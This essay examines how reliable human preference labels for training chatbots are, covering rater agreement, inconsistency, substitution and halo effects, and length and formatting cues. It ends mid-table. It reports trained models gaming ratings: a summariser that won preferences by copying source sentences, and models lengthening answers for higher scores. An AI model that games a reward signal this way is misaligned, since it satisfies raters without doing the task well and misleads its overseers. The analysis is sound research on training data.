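Developers often report their raters' agreement rate. In 2022, for example, Anthropic's researchers and raters agreed on 63% of comparisons. For a choice between two options, this corresponds to a correlation of about .26, slightly below the essay readers' correlation. At least three quite different situations would produce this level of agreement.

Two raters could agree on about 63% of pairs for at least three reasons. They might share a standard and each apply it correctly about 75% of the time, in which case they would agree whenever both were right or both were wrong (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 ≈ 0.63). They might each apply their own standard without error, but have standards that conflict on 37% of pairs. Or they might agree on the 26% of pairs with a clear winner and choose more or less at random on the other 74%, where half of their choices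 would match by chance.

| Why the raters agree 63% of the time | How often a rater would repeat a choice | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| One standard, with random slips | About 63% | More raters for each pair |
| Two standards, with no slips | 100% | Deciding which standard applies |
| Nothing to choose between many of the pairs | About 63% | A button for ties |

In the first situation, a majority of five raters would be right about 90% of the time. In the second, adding raters would only show how many people hold each standard. Real datasets probably contain a mix of all three situations.

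Asking raters to judge the same pairs again would show whether they are consistent, but not whether a changed answer was a random slip or a guess on a pair too close to call. To distinguish the two, the developer needs many raters on each pair. Slips would be spread fairly evenly across pairs, while guessing would occur only in the close ones.

An agreement rate alone does not show why raters disagree. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports, and any two agreed 71.4% of the time. The researchers treat this rate as a practical upper limit for any model trained on the labels. Their model predicted 65.7% of the preferences correctly, and they attribute most of the remaining errors to "genuinely ambiguous samples".

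That limit would make sense if the experts had been choosing at random on close pairs. But if they shared a standard and made random mistakes, each would have been right about 83% of the time. A model that had learned the standard perfectly would then match an individual expert on 83% of pairs, well above the supposed limit. This is plausible, because Anthropic's reward model agreed with the company's researchers slightly more often than the company's human raters did. The experts agreed more about law and science than about the arts and daily life. This would be expected if subjective topics produce more close calls, but also if people's standards vary more for the arts.

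### Which comparisons people dispute

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses. It counted a pair as disputed if raters preferred different responses and at least one of them felt strongly. By this measure, raters disputed 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

The researchers then went through samples of the disputed pairs and assigned likely causes, often more than one per pair. In one case, a user told the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described the server as robust and scalable, while the other printed a command prompt and asked what to do next. Both are fair readings of the request. Unclear requests like this one contributed to 20% of the disputes in MultiPref and 22% in HelpSteer2. Differences in length contributed to 38% and 44%, and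 errors in the responses to 14% and 24%. Zhang and colleagues concluded that most disputes come from individual taste, not from mistakes by raters.

The evidence doesn't quite establish this. The researchers looked for causes only in disputed pairs, and two responses can differ in length without that being the reason raters disagree. They would need to show that such differences are less common in pairs on which raters agree. They would also need a second round of ratings to find out how many of the disputes were random slips.

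Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models predicted a winner about as decisively when raters disagreed about a pair of responses as when they agreed, even after training on every rater's individual labels. A chatbot trained with such a model will learn to give the responses that one side prefers.

How researchers ask the question also affects which items raters dispute. For *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) recruited 33 raters from a graduate computer science course to judge 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's dataset. They asked about "quality" and deliberately left the word undefined. In one format, the raters scored each response separately from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both responses and chose the better one or neither. Each rater did both tasks on the same material at different times, and two raters judged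 every item.

Two raters reached the same verdict on 54% of response pairs when they scored each response separately, and on 59% when they compared the two directly. Although overall agreement was similar, the most strongly disputed items overlapped little between the two formats (.25 on a scale from 0 to 1).

Raters did not agree with themselves much more often than they agreed with each other. The same rater's choices in the two formats matched 60% of the time. Only about 12% of the cases were reversals. In the other mismatches, the rater had a preference in one format and none in the other.

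Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the difficulty of an item depends more on the design of the task than on the item itself. This may be too strong, because with only two raters per item, the list of disputed items would change somewhat between rounds even if the format stayed the same. Repeating one format would show how much. Still, developers often throw out disputed items on the assumption that they are inherently ambiguous. The original release of HelpSteer2, for example, left out pairs with high disagreement. If Dsouza and Kovatchev are even partly right, asking raters a different question would have changed which pairs were left out.

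### When the same person rates the same thing twice

Because Converse interviewed the same people repeatedly, he could show that their answers changed. Few preference datasets include repeated items, so there is much less evidence on how often raters of AI outputs change their minds.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people compared answers to their own past questions. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the comparisons again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time, with strong preferences staying the same 74% of the time and slight ones 59%. With so few comparisons, the true overall figure could plausibly be from about 57% to 79%, and a switch to "about the same" counted as a change. Still, these people had asked the questions themselves and should have had a better idea than most raters of what they wanted. The researchers tested their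 models only on the strong preferences.

Raters may be more consistent in some kinds of judgement than in others. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled the function of each, then repeated the task months later. The expert divided the myths in much the same places but gave the segments different labels. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single reader, but people plausibly find it easier to be consistent about where a passage ends than about its function.

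In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many of the labels used to train chatbots may not record genuine preferences. To test this, they searched two existing datasets for cases where one person had rated the same or similar material more than once.

In the first dataset, PRISM, participants rated answers by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show it to them. In the second, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. A question about the weather in Seattle marked 0, and one about trafficking children across borders marked 100. Between those two examples, people used their own values to choose a score.

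Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of similar prompts, and called a person's two scores inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. They chose 15 points because it was roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in people's scores. In PRISM, 136 of 683 candidate pairs (20%) were inconsistent, compared with 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

Many of the 136 were not true repeats. In only 65 had the person rated the same answer to the same prompt, and someone who gives different scores to different answers isn't being inconsistent. The researchers then kept only the 44 cases in which the answers also came from the same model, and sorted them into four categories:

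| Category | Cases | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | The rater has no real preference | A friendly reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | The rater forms a preference on the spot | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | The rater misunderstands the task or doesn't read the answer | An answer that only repeated the prompt, rated 47 and 1 |
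| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | The rater cares but has not made up their mind | An answer agreeing with a political statement about insurrection, rated 63 and 85 |

In the greeting example, the chatbot replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and it is hard to see what opinion of this reply could justify all three scores.

The simplest alternative explanation for a rater's inconsistent scores is inattention. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with the content and wording of the prompt, so carelessness is unlikely to explain all of them. But someone can pass an attention check and still rate a greeting carelessly because little seems to depend on it. A careless rater and one with no preference would produce the same erratic scores.

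The rater may also have had a stable opinion that the greeting was fine. On a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", "fine" could mean 50, because nothing about the reply was special, or 100, because nothing was wrong with it. Another participant gave both 100 and 50 to the same polite response to a thank-you message. In such cases, the person may know what they think but not how to express it on the scale.

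A score of 10 is harder to explain this way, but PRISM's design may explain it. Kirk and colleagues showed participants up to four answers to their opening message, and the model with the highest score continued the conversation. A participant might have marked down a good greeting because another model's was more engaging, or because they wanted to talk to a different model. In later turns, participants saw two answers from the same model side by side, and short replies could be identical. Some of the 44 cases may therefore have come from a single screen rather than separate occasions.

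The sample is also very small. If one person scores the same greeting three times, those scores make three pairs, so one person may account for three of the 25 non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues classified only inconsistent cases, so their four categories cannot show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general.

The classification depended on the researchers' judgement. Among other things, they asked whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, and they generally answered no for greetings. They found that all 18 inconsistencies on generic content were non-attitudes and took this as some evidence that their categories reflected real distinctions, but the result follows almost automatically from how they defined the categories. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently, and that a non-attitude can look exactly like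 a very unstable constructed preference.

PluriHarms compared scores on seven pairs of similar prompts, because nobody rated an identical prompt twice. One researcher judged three of the pairs equivalent in meaning, and on these, 17% of people's scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to maximise a reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. An engineer would probably see these as much the same request. Someone who doesn't know what boron does in a reactor might see sabotage in the first and a question about efficiency in the second. Their scores would then differ because they misunderstood a prompt, even if their view of harm was stable.

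The group averages are more informative than this one extreme case. The first reactor prompt averaged 80 and the second 65, so the wording moved people's scores in the same direction, and adding more raters would not remove the difference. In another pair, about reverse-engineering an app, 22% of people changed their scores by more than 30 points, but the changes cancelled out, leaving averages of 48 and 49.

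### Do inconsistent raters change the verdict?

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the less consistent raters from PluriHarms reverses the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. This would be a serious problem for developers, but the figure is not based on repeated ratings.

The researchers grouped the prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy. They measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme and divided this by the variation in random sets of that person's scores. People with a low ratio counted as consistent. But Li and colleagues had chosen prompts to range from harmless to dangerous, so scores within a theme ought to vary. Suppose a theme contains five prompts of increasing danger. One rater scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, matching the increase in danger, and another reacts only to the topic and gives all five a 90. If the two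 raters' other scores are equally varied, the second rater will count as more consistent.

This might also explain why the "consistent" raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take the gap to mean that unstable raters are too permissive. It could equally mean that people who rate by topic tend to mark harmless questions about alarming subjects as harmful.

The 18.6% figure is also higher than the detailed results suggest. The researchers simulated panels of five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Using only the more consistent raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%. Using only the less consistent raters changed it on 11 prompts. The 18.6% appears to add the two together. Most of the prompts were borderline by design, so any filter that separated strict raters from lenient ones would have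 changed some verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether filtering raters this way would produce a better reward model.

### Steady raters who mean different things

Even a good consistency test would not detect raters who always apply the same unintended meaning. In the earlier example, the chatbot left the invented illness out of the refund letter. A rater who takes "aligned" to mean obedient may give that letter a 3 every time, and one who takes it to mean honest may give it a 6 every time, so both would pass a retest. A rater who sees the point of both readings might waver between 3 and 6 and fail the retest.

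Removing inconsistent raters could leave a developer with those who interpret the goal most narrowly. For example, a rater who always picks the longer answer would get a perfect score for consistency.

Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that their checks cannot detect raters who each consistently apply a different meaning, and warn that developers may mistake the resulting disagreement for a difference in values.

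In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored the similarity of two AI responses on a five-point scale, and later saw some of the pairs again in reverse order. No rater changed a score by more than one point, though that is a lenient test of consistency on a five-point scale. Different raters agreed only weakly about overall similarity, at .37 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed more about similarity of form (.61) than similarity of meaning (.33). Each rater seems to have had a consistent idea of what "similar" meant, but that idea differed between raters.

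Developers can look for such differences by interviewing raters about how they understood the question. They can also check whether raters who agree on most items disagree on one kind, such as refusals. Diederich's method would work too, but it needs many people to rate the same items, as his 53 readers did, and most preference datasets have only a handful of raters for each pair.

In PluriHarms, all 100 people rated all 150 prompts. Li and colleagues used it to look for links between people's harm scores and their backgrounds, values and personalities. For example, people with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher scores, and more educated people tended to give lower ones. But such traits on their own explained only about 2% of the variation in scores, partly because most of the variation was between prompts. A developer will therefore learn little from a demographic questionnaire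 about what a particular rater means by "harmful".

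## Substitution: answering an easier question instead

A rater who always picks the longer answer may believe that longer answers are better, or may be in a hurry and find length quick to judge. A rater can also do what psychologists call substitution, sincerely trying to judge which answer is more aligned but judging which is longer instead, without noticing.

### How an easier question takes over

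The standard account of substitution comes from *Representativeness Revisited* (Kahneman and Frederick, 2002). Substitution occurs when people asked to judge one property, the target, instead judge a related one that comes to mind more easily. *Maps of Bounded Rationality* (Kahneman, 2002), the text of Kahneman's Nobel lecture, gives the example of a person estimating what share of long-distance relationships end within a year. Few people know the figure, but most can tell at once whether they remember couples who broke up quickly, and they may base their estimate on that.

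Substitution therefore requires a target that is hard to judge, a related property that takes no effort to judge, and a person who doesn't notice the swap. People check their first thoughts, but only lightly. Frederick told students that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs $1 more than the ball, then asked for the price of the ball. Almost everyone first thinks of 10 cents. The right answer is 5 cents, and 47 of 93 students at Princeton and 164 of 293 at the University of Michigan got it wrong. Those students could have caught the mistake by adding the two prices.

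An undefined goal makes substitution easier. In the refund example, a rater can see immediately that the chatbot's letter is polite, but has to think about whether leaving out the invented illness makes the reply more aligned or less. Politeness seems close enough to alignment to pass a quick check, and the rater can't catch the mistake by adding up two prices. The rater may not even realise there was a choice to make. Kahneman describes a shape that people read as a letter among letters and as a number among numbers. People who see only one version don't notice that the shape could be read the other way.

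Expertise only partly protects people from substitution. Kahneman and Amos Tversky began their research with a 1969 survey of 84 people at psychology meetings, some of whom had written statistics textbooks. According to Kahneman and Frederick, the respondents trusted small samples too much, although most could have worked out the right answers with a rough calculation.

To test for substitution directly, Kahneman and Tversky wrote a description of Tom W., an invented graduate student with a tidy mind, a dull writing style and a weakness for corny puns. They asked three groups of people about nine fields of study:

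- One group ranked the fields by how much Tom resembled a typical student in each.
- Another estimated how many students each field had.
- The last group, psychology graduate students, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying each.

The researchers had written the description to fit the less popular fields, so the first two sets of answers correlated at −.65. They told the last group that the description came from unreliable personality tests that Tom had taken at school. These students' average ranking by likelihood still correlated at .97 with the ranking by resemblance, although the sensible response was to ignore most of the description and rank the popular fields highest. They had apparently judged how well Tom fitted each stereotype and reported that judgment as a probability.

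The .97 is a correlation between group averages, which vary much less than one person's answers, so it is strong evidence about the group but doesn't show that every student did this. A developer could copy the design by asking some raters which of two replies is more aligned, others which is more polite, and others which is longer. If the answers about alignment closely followed the answers about politeness, even on pairs chosen so that the more polite reply was less honest, that would suggest the raters, like the psychology students, were answering an easier question than the one they were asked.

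Kahneman accepts that people sometimes understand a question differently rather than substituting an easier one. For example, people's estimates of a basketball team's chance of winning correlated at .99 with ratings of how strong the two teams were, and it is reasonable to read the question as one about strength. But he finds it very unlikely that educated people think "probable" means "similar". That reply depends on "probable" having a settled meaning. Treating "aligned" as a synonym for "polite" may be unusual, but it is much harder to call it a mistake.

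### Haste, haloes and fair signs

Satisficing can produce the same ratings as substitution. A satisficing rater is saving effort and would probably do better with more time or better pay. A rater who has substituted may be working hard on the wrong question, and extra effort will help only if it leads the rater to notice. In practice the two overlap, because people under time pressure check their first thoughts less. Kahneman adds that people in a good mood also check less, and developers can't easily control raters' moods.

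The halo effect occurs when an overall impression of someone or something influences ratings of its separate properties. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named it in 1920, after finding that army officers' ratings of their men's physique, intelligence, leadership and character correlated too strongly to be believable. Officers who thought well of a man seemed to rate him highly on everything. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed students a filmed interview with a college teacher who had a foreign accent and who acted warm in one version and cold in the other. Students who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent more appealing, although the man and his accent were the same in both. They generally denied that liking him had affected these ratings.

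A halo effect requires at least two ratings, and typically occurs when a rater's overall impression of a response influences their ratings of its specific qualities. A rater who likes a response may give it a high score for accuracy without checking its facts. Substitution can work in the opposite direction, when a rater judges the whole response by one quality that is easy to assess. The two can also occur in sequence. A friendly tone might raise the overall rating, which then raises the rating for accuracy.

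Kahneman describes a study in which people judged 37 public causes by importance, by how much they would donate, by whether they wanted political action, and by how satisfying it would feel to contribute. All four rankings were very similar. Kahneman argues that people reported the same emotional reaction on all four scales. If he is right, annotators asked to score helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness separately may also report the same reaction on all three scales.

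A rater can also reasonably use a cue as evidence. For example, blur is a good sign of distance because distant mountains look blurred. But on a hazy day nearby mountains look blurred too, so people who rely on blur will overestimate how far away they are. People can see the haze and could correct for it, but Kahneman reports that they mostly don't.

This suggests a way to separate inference from substitution. Suppose raters prefer responses with citations, and the developer then tells them a program added the citations at random. Raters who had treated citations as a sign of careful research should now care much less about them. If raters still prefer the cited responses as strongly as before, they were not using the citations as evidence, although they might like having them.

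### The case that raters substitute

The argument that raters of AI outputs substitute an easier question for the one on the form has three premises:

1. A cue, such as length, predicts the ratings.
2. The cue is no part of the goal.
3. The raters would have answered differently if they had judged the goal itself.

If all three premises hold, annotators have judged at least some outputs by the cue instead of the goal. Critics of preference data usually have good evidence for the first premise, but they sometimes write as though it alone proved substitution.

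The second premise is easy to state for Tom W., because how well he fits a stereotype differs from how likely he is to study a subject. It is much harder to state when the goal is undefined. Politeness was part of the goal for Anthropic's 2022 raters, at least if they read the expanded instructions, which described a polite assistant. When raters are asked only which reply is "better", nobody has told them whether politeness counts. A critic who claims that it doesn't needs a standard from outside the rating form, and there are at least three candidates.

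The hard question could be which output better fits what the designer privately meant. The designer can label a sample of pairs and see where the raters' labels differ, as Anthropic's researchers did in 2022. This makes sense if the designer wants a particular kind of chatbot. But it seems unfair to accuse raters of avoiding a question nobody told them, and a mismatch might only show that the instructions were poor. Also, a designer who hasn't decided whether politeness counts has no private standard to apply.

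Another standard is what raters would endorse on reflection. Kahneman and Tversky relied on it in their work on framing, the effect of a problem's wording on people's decisions. In their best-known example, a disease threatens to kill 600 people. Most people choose a programme that will certainly save 200 over a gamble on saving everyone. When the researchers described the same certain outcome as 400 deaths, most people chose the gamble. People who saw both versions almost always concluded that they should make the same choice in both, so by their own judgment the wording should not have mattered.

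A developer could do something similar by showing a rater that they had picked the longer response in 18 of 20 pairs and asking whether they stood by those choices. A rater who says "I was fooled by the padding" has admitted an error without the developer having to define the goal. The rater's own judgment on reflection is probably the fairest standard when the developer has deliberately left the goal to the raters. Its weakness is that a rater with no settled view may form one during the conversation, and a different conversation might have produced a different view.

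The remaining candidate is an outside check, such as whether a factual claim is true or a computer program runs. This avoids having to guess what the designer intended or trust the rater's reconsidered judgment. But most requests, such as one for a goldfish poem, have no such check, and where one exists it covers only part of what makes a response good. Using truth as the check also means deciding that truth is part of the goal, though few people would object.

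The same rating can be right by one of these standards and wrong by another. Suppose a rater gives the refund letter a 3 out of 7 for alignment because it disappoints the user, and the developer privately wanted an obedient chatbot. The low score is then right by the designer's standard. On reflection, the rater might decide that the chatbot was right not to lie for the user, and regret the score. An outside checker would find nothing false in the letter. Anyone who reports that raters were "biased" against honest letters has chosen between these standards, even if they don't say so.

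Even if everyone agrees that a cue isn't part of the goal, the raters may have reached the right answers by using it, as people do when they judge a mountain's distance by how blurred it looks on a clear day. The third premise is therefore a separate claim about what would have happened, and ratings alone cannot establish it.

### When the longer answer deserves to win

It is tempting to think that a large enough win rate must reveal a bias. A simple calculation shows why it need not.

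Suppose that raters judge quality perfectly and pay no attention to length. For each pair, take the difference in quality between the two answers and the difference in length. Assume that the two differences are jointly normal, so that each follows a bell curve, and that they correlate at 0.5, perhaps because better answers tend to explain more. The better answer always wins, and the chance that it is also the longer one is:

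P(longer answer wins) = 1/2 + arcsin(0.5) / π = 1/2 + 1/6 ≈ 67%

When the differences in length and quality between answers A and B are measured in standard deviations, the difference in quality is 0.5 times the difference in length, plus 0.87 times a remainder unrelated to length. If each pair is plotted as a point, with the difference in length on the horizontal axis and the remainder on the vertical axis, the points form a round cloud in which every direction from the centre is equally likely. One line through the centre separates the pairs in which A is longer from those in which B is longer. A second line, at 60 degrees to the first, separates the pairs in which A is better from those in which B is better. The longer answer is worse only in two opposite 60-degree wedges between the lines. Together these wedges cover a third of the circle, so the longer answer is better in the other two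 thirds of pairs.

Suppose instead that longer answers are no better on average, but biased raters add a bonus for length, worth 0.58 standard deviations of quality for each standard deviation of extra length. The longer answer again wins 67% of the time, but these raters pick the worse answer in one pair out of six, while the unbiased raters never do. A developer with only the labels and word counts could not tell the two groups of raters apart.

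Raters who seem to ignore length can also be biased. If better answers tend to be longer, with the same correlation of 0.5, but raters prefer the longer answer only half the time, they must be marking answers down for length.

### What other evidence can add

The most common remedy is regression, which estimates how much each feature contributes to the ratings while holding the others fixed. To find out whether length matters beyond quality, the developer needs a separate measure of quality, which is usually imperfect. Suppose that half of the variation in that measure is noise and that the raters, as before, judge only true quality. Length carries some information about true quality that the noisy measure misses, so the regression will still give length nearly half as much weight as measured quality, and the raters would appear to have a length bias that they don't have.

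Statistical controls can also remove real effects. If an answer is longer because it includes a useful warning, controlling for the number of warnings will make length seem irrelevant, while controlling for length may hide part of why people liked the warning.

Edited pairs separate the effect of a cue from other differences between responses. The researcher takes one response, changes a single cue, and shows both versions to the same raters or each version to different raters. If the ratings change, the cue must have caused it. Some cues are hard to change on their own. A researcher can add headings without changing the other words, but it is hard to double an answer's length without adding content. Raters who see both versions may also guess that the cue is supposed to matter. It helps to pair a good answer with a worse one, add the cue to the worse one, and count how many raters switch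 to preferring the worse answer.

Diederich found that readers gave the same essays higher grades when a label said the writers came from an honours class than when it said they came from a regular class. It is unusually clear here that the label was not part of the goal, which was to grade the essay. Even if honours students write better on average, a reader who has just read an essay should need very little help from a guess about its author.

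Researchers can also ask raters for their reasons. This is easy and sometimes reveals that a rater has misunderstood the task, but the students in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment could not report what had influenced them. Some of those who had seen the cold teacher believed that they disliked him because of his accent and mannerisms, when in fact they disliked his accent and mannerisms because they disliked him. A rater who says "this one is more accurate" may have chosen the output for that reason, or may believe it is more accurate because they had already chosen it.

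Tracking what people read shows which parts of a response they could have considered. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), 300 raters compared 1,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's dataset, with three raters for each pair. They were told to pick the more helpful response. The text was blurred until the rater moved the mouse over it, so the software could record which words each person uncovered and for how long.

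Raters often decided before they had finished reading. They skipped an average of 22 words in the response they rejected and 16 in the one they chose, mostly towards the end. The researchers suspect that people recognise a poor response early and stop reading. Some responses may also have lost because raters never reached their best part. When raters reread something, it was most often the response they ended up choosing, which looks more like confirming a decision than testing it.

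This kind of evidence is most useful for ruling out explanations. If a rater never uncovered the sentence containing a false claim, the rater cannot have approved of the claim or forgiven it. The evidence is less useful for showing why something mattered. In one of the study's examples, a user asked for interesting flavourings for beef patties, and one response claimed that the most interesting thing about mayonnaise is its use as a weapon. The rater lingered over this phrase and then chose the response that contained it. We can't tell from the record whether the rater found the phrase funny or confusing, or chose the response in spite of it.

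Mouse movements only approximate where people look. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) used an eye tracker with 24 people, who read two responses to each request and picked one. Readers spent slightly longer on each word of the "rejected" responses, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, while the "chosen" responses had more words. These labels came from the people who had built the original dataset years before, and the researchers did not use their own readers' choices in this comparison, so it doesn't show what drives a preference. A program that predicts reading times from the text alone also found a smaller difference in the same direction, so some of the difference probably came from the wording of the responses.

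Random assignment would make such records more useful. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) recorded gaze and mouse positions about ten times a second while users questioned chatbots and judged the replies. The researchers randomly told the chatbots to answer in bullet points. Any consistent difference in where users look or what they prefer must then result from that instruction, though it may change what a chatbot says as well as the format.

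### Finding cues without guessing them first

All these methods require somebody to suspect a cue before testing it, so researchers have learned most about the cues they thought of, such as length. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) developed a method that looks for cues automatically. They applied it to seven datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers.

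They first turn each response into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents what a text is about and how it is written. Subtracting one response's embedding from the other's captures how the pair differs, but people can't interpret the resulting numbers. They then train a small neural network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild these differences from only 32 features, using about four for each pair. Because it can use so few at once, each feature tends to capture something recognisable, such as one response using emojis when the other doesn't.

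The network learns the features without seeing which response won. These features show what the dataset can measure. For example, if both responses in every pair are polite, no number of labels will show whether raters care about politeness.

To describe each feature, the researchers give a language model five pairs in which the feature is strong and ask what distinguishes the responses. A second model then uses the description to judge 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the description only if those judgements match the feature's actual values better than chance.

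Only then do they bring in the labels. For each feature in turn, they fit a regression that predicts the winner from that feature and the difference in word count. The result is the average change in a response's predicted win rate when it has the feature, with length held fixed. These are some of the results:

| Dataset | What the response does | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
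| Anthropic, 2022 | Gives direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Keeps to a neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Suggests practical steps over abstract advice | +17 |
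| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

The features explain a good part of the labels. They predicted preferences with a score of 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.77 for a full reward model. They also partly match the reasons raters gave. Some raters in the Community Alignment dataset wrote down why they chose a response. In 5,000 comparisons, the reason matched at least one of the pair's active features 60% of the time, compared with 33% for the same number of randomly chosen inactive features.

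Movva and colleagues warn that they cannot be sure any of these features caused the raters' choices. They control for length but not for everything else that might accompany a feature; responses with headings, for example, may also be better organised. They add that a reward model will learn a feature that predicts the labels whether or not it was the cause. So even if the raters were choosing better organisation rather than headings, a chatbot trained with that reward model could still learn to add headings.

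The raters probably marked down responses about sustainability because they were irrelevant, as good raters should. When the researchers read the examples, they found that the users had not asked about sustainability. Dislike of environmentalism is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The method missed the irrelevance because it compares the two responses without using the request. (The researchers had tried including the request, but the predictions did not improve.) A reward model trained on these labels might still penalise sustainability when a user does ask about it.

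Other rows have equally innocent explanations. For example, some raters in Anthropic's dataset may have preferred direct advice because they were following the dog-and-cat example in their instructions, not because they were impatient.

Arena's voters voted heavily against refusals, and the researchers, who call these votes misaligned, confirmed that many of the refused requests were toxic. Reversing the labels on the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest raised a reward model's accuracy on a safety test from 9% to 46% (guessing would score 25%) without making it worse at other things. This is useful to a developer who wants a safe chatbot, but it doesn't show that voters answered an easier question. Arena asks visitors which response best fits their needs, and someone who wanted a toxic answer and voted for one has answered that question correctly, even though the vote falls short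 of the developer's standard.

The datasets also conflict. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and Arena but lowered it in Anthropic's dataset. If raters everywhere fell back on the same few easy cues, the results should have been more alike. Some features helped across the datasets, notably direct, relevant answers and structured formatting. The effects of most others depended on who was rating, what they were rating and why.

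### The raters who rewarded copying

The best-known suspected case of substitution in this field is in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues wanted a model to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Raters saw four summaries at a time and picked the best. According to the instructions, a good summary was useful, "a good summary in general", accurate about the important points, and able to make sense on its own. A summary was bad if it included information not in the original.

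After training on 60,000 of these judgements, the model mostly copied sentences from the text it was summarizing. It took 98% of its sentences word for word from news articles and 71% from Reddit posts. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 84% of news articles and 96% of Reddit posts. Just copying the first three sentences of the original beat the human summaries even more often, for 89% of news articles and 97% of Reddit posts, and narrowly beat the trained model as well.

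Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for the copying. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and the instructions penalised inaccuracy but not copying. The researchers checked 30 news summaries and 30 Reddit summaries from each model. The copying model was accurate on 29 of the news articles and 26 of the Reddit posts, while a model trained on human-written summaries, which paraphrased more, was accurate on 19 and 8. On this account, copying was a fair sign of accuracy, which the raters had been told to look for.

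The researchers doubted that this fully explained the ratings, because it did not explain why raters preferred copied text to summaries written by people. They suggested that some raters mainly checked whether a summary had been copied, which is very easy and let them work quickly. If so, these raters had replaced "Is this a good summary?" with "Are these sentences in the article?" They would be substituting if they did this without noticing, but satisficing if they did it knowingly to save time.

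The evidence for this is indirect. Nobody recorded how the raters made their choices, and the researchers did not report how accurate the human summaries were. The Reddit users summarised their own posts, so they could easily have mentioned something that the post left out. A rater who followed the instructions strictly would have had to penalise the summary for that. To establish the third premise, the researchers would have needed to show that the same raters would have chosen differently if they had judged the summaries as summaries.

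Agreement rates are a further hint of substitution. On a sample of Reddit summaries, two researchers picked the same best summary out of four 61% of the time, two raters 46% of the time, and a researcher and a rater 38% of the time. These figures come from the paper's appendix, but its main text gives 46% for a researcher and a rater. If the raters had applied the same standard as the researchers with more random error, they should have agreed with the researchers at least as often as with each other, as they did on a separate task about cheerful writing. The raters may share a shortcut, or they may share a different but defensible idea of a good summary. The gap between 46% and 38% also might not be real, since the margins of error are as large as five points.

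Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking raters to describe what is wrong with a summary, or to correct it, instead of asking which summary is best. A rater who had only checked for copying would then have little to write about a summary that copied the wrong three sentences.

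## Length, detail and formatting

Length is the best-documented cue in preference data. Raters see it before they start reading, and researchers can measure it by counting, whereas measuring accuracy or tact would take a second set of judgements. Longer answers are also often more complete, so favouring them may be reasonable.

Length is also easy for a chatbot to increase. In *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (2024), Oh, Kim and colleagues asked language models to write five answers to the same request that would deserve scores from 1 to 5. The answer OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote for the higher score was longer in at least 96% of pairs on each of three tasks, including one whose instructions defined a helpful response as concise.

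### Four things that "longer" can mean

Suppose a chatbot is revising a letter that asks an airline for a refund. It could repeat the request in different words, which only adds length. It could quote the fare rule that allows a refund, which adds information. It could say that it compared several approaches, which would suggest effort even if it hadn't. It could also put the same sentences under headings and bold the dates, which changes only the layout.

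Length, detail and formatting usually come together. An answer with more facts needs more words, and a writer is more likely to break up a long answer with headings. A study that measures only word count will therefore attribute the effects of detail and formatting to length. Raters who want information will often choose the same answer as raters who are impressed by length.

### How often the longer answer wins

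Oh and colleagues compared what predicts human choices on three tasks, using a method they call PROFILE. For each feature, they counted the pairs in which the preferred answer had more of it, subtracted the pairs in which it had less, and divided by the total. A score of 0.257 for length, for example, means that the longer answer won about 63% of the time. Converted in this way, their scores look like this:

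| Task | Longer answer wins | Answer with more facts wins | Best predictor of human choices |
|---|---|---|---|
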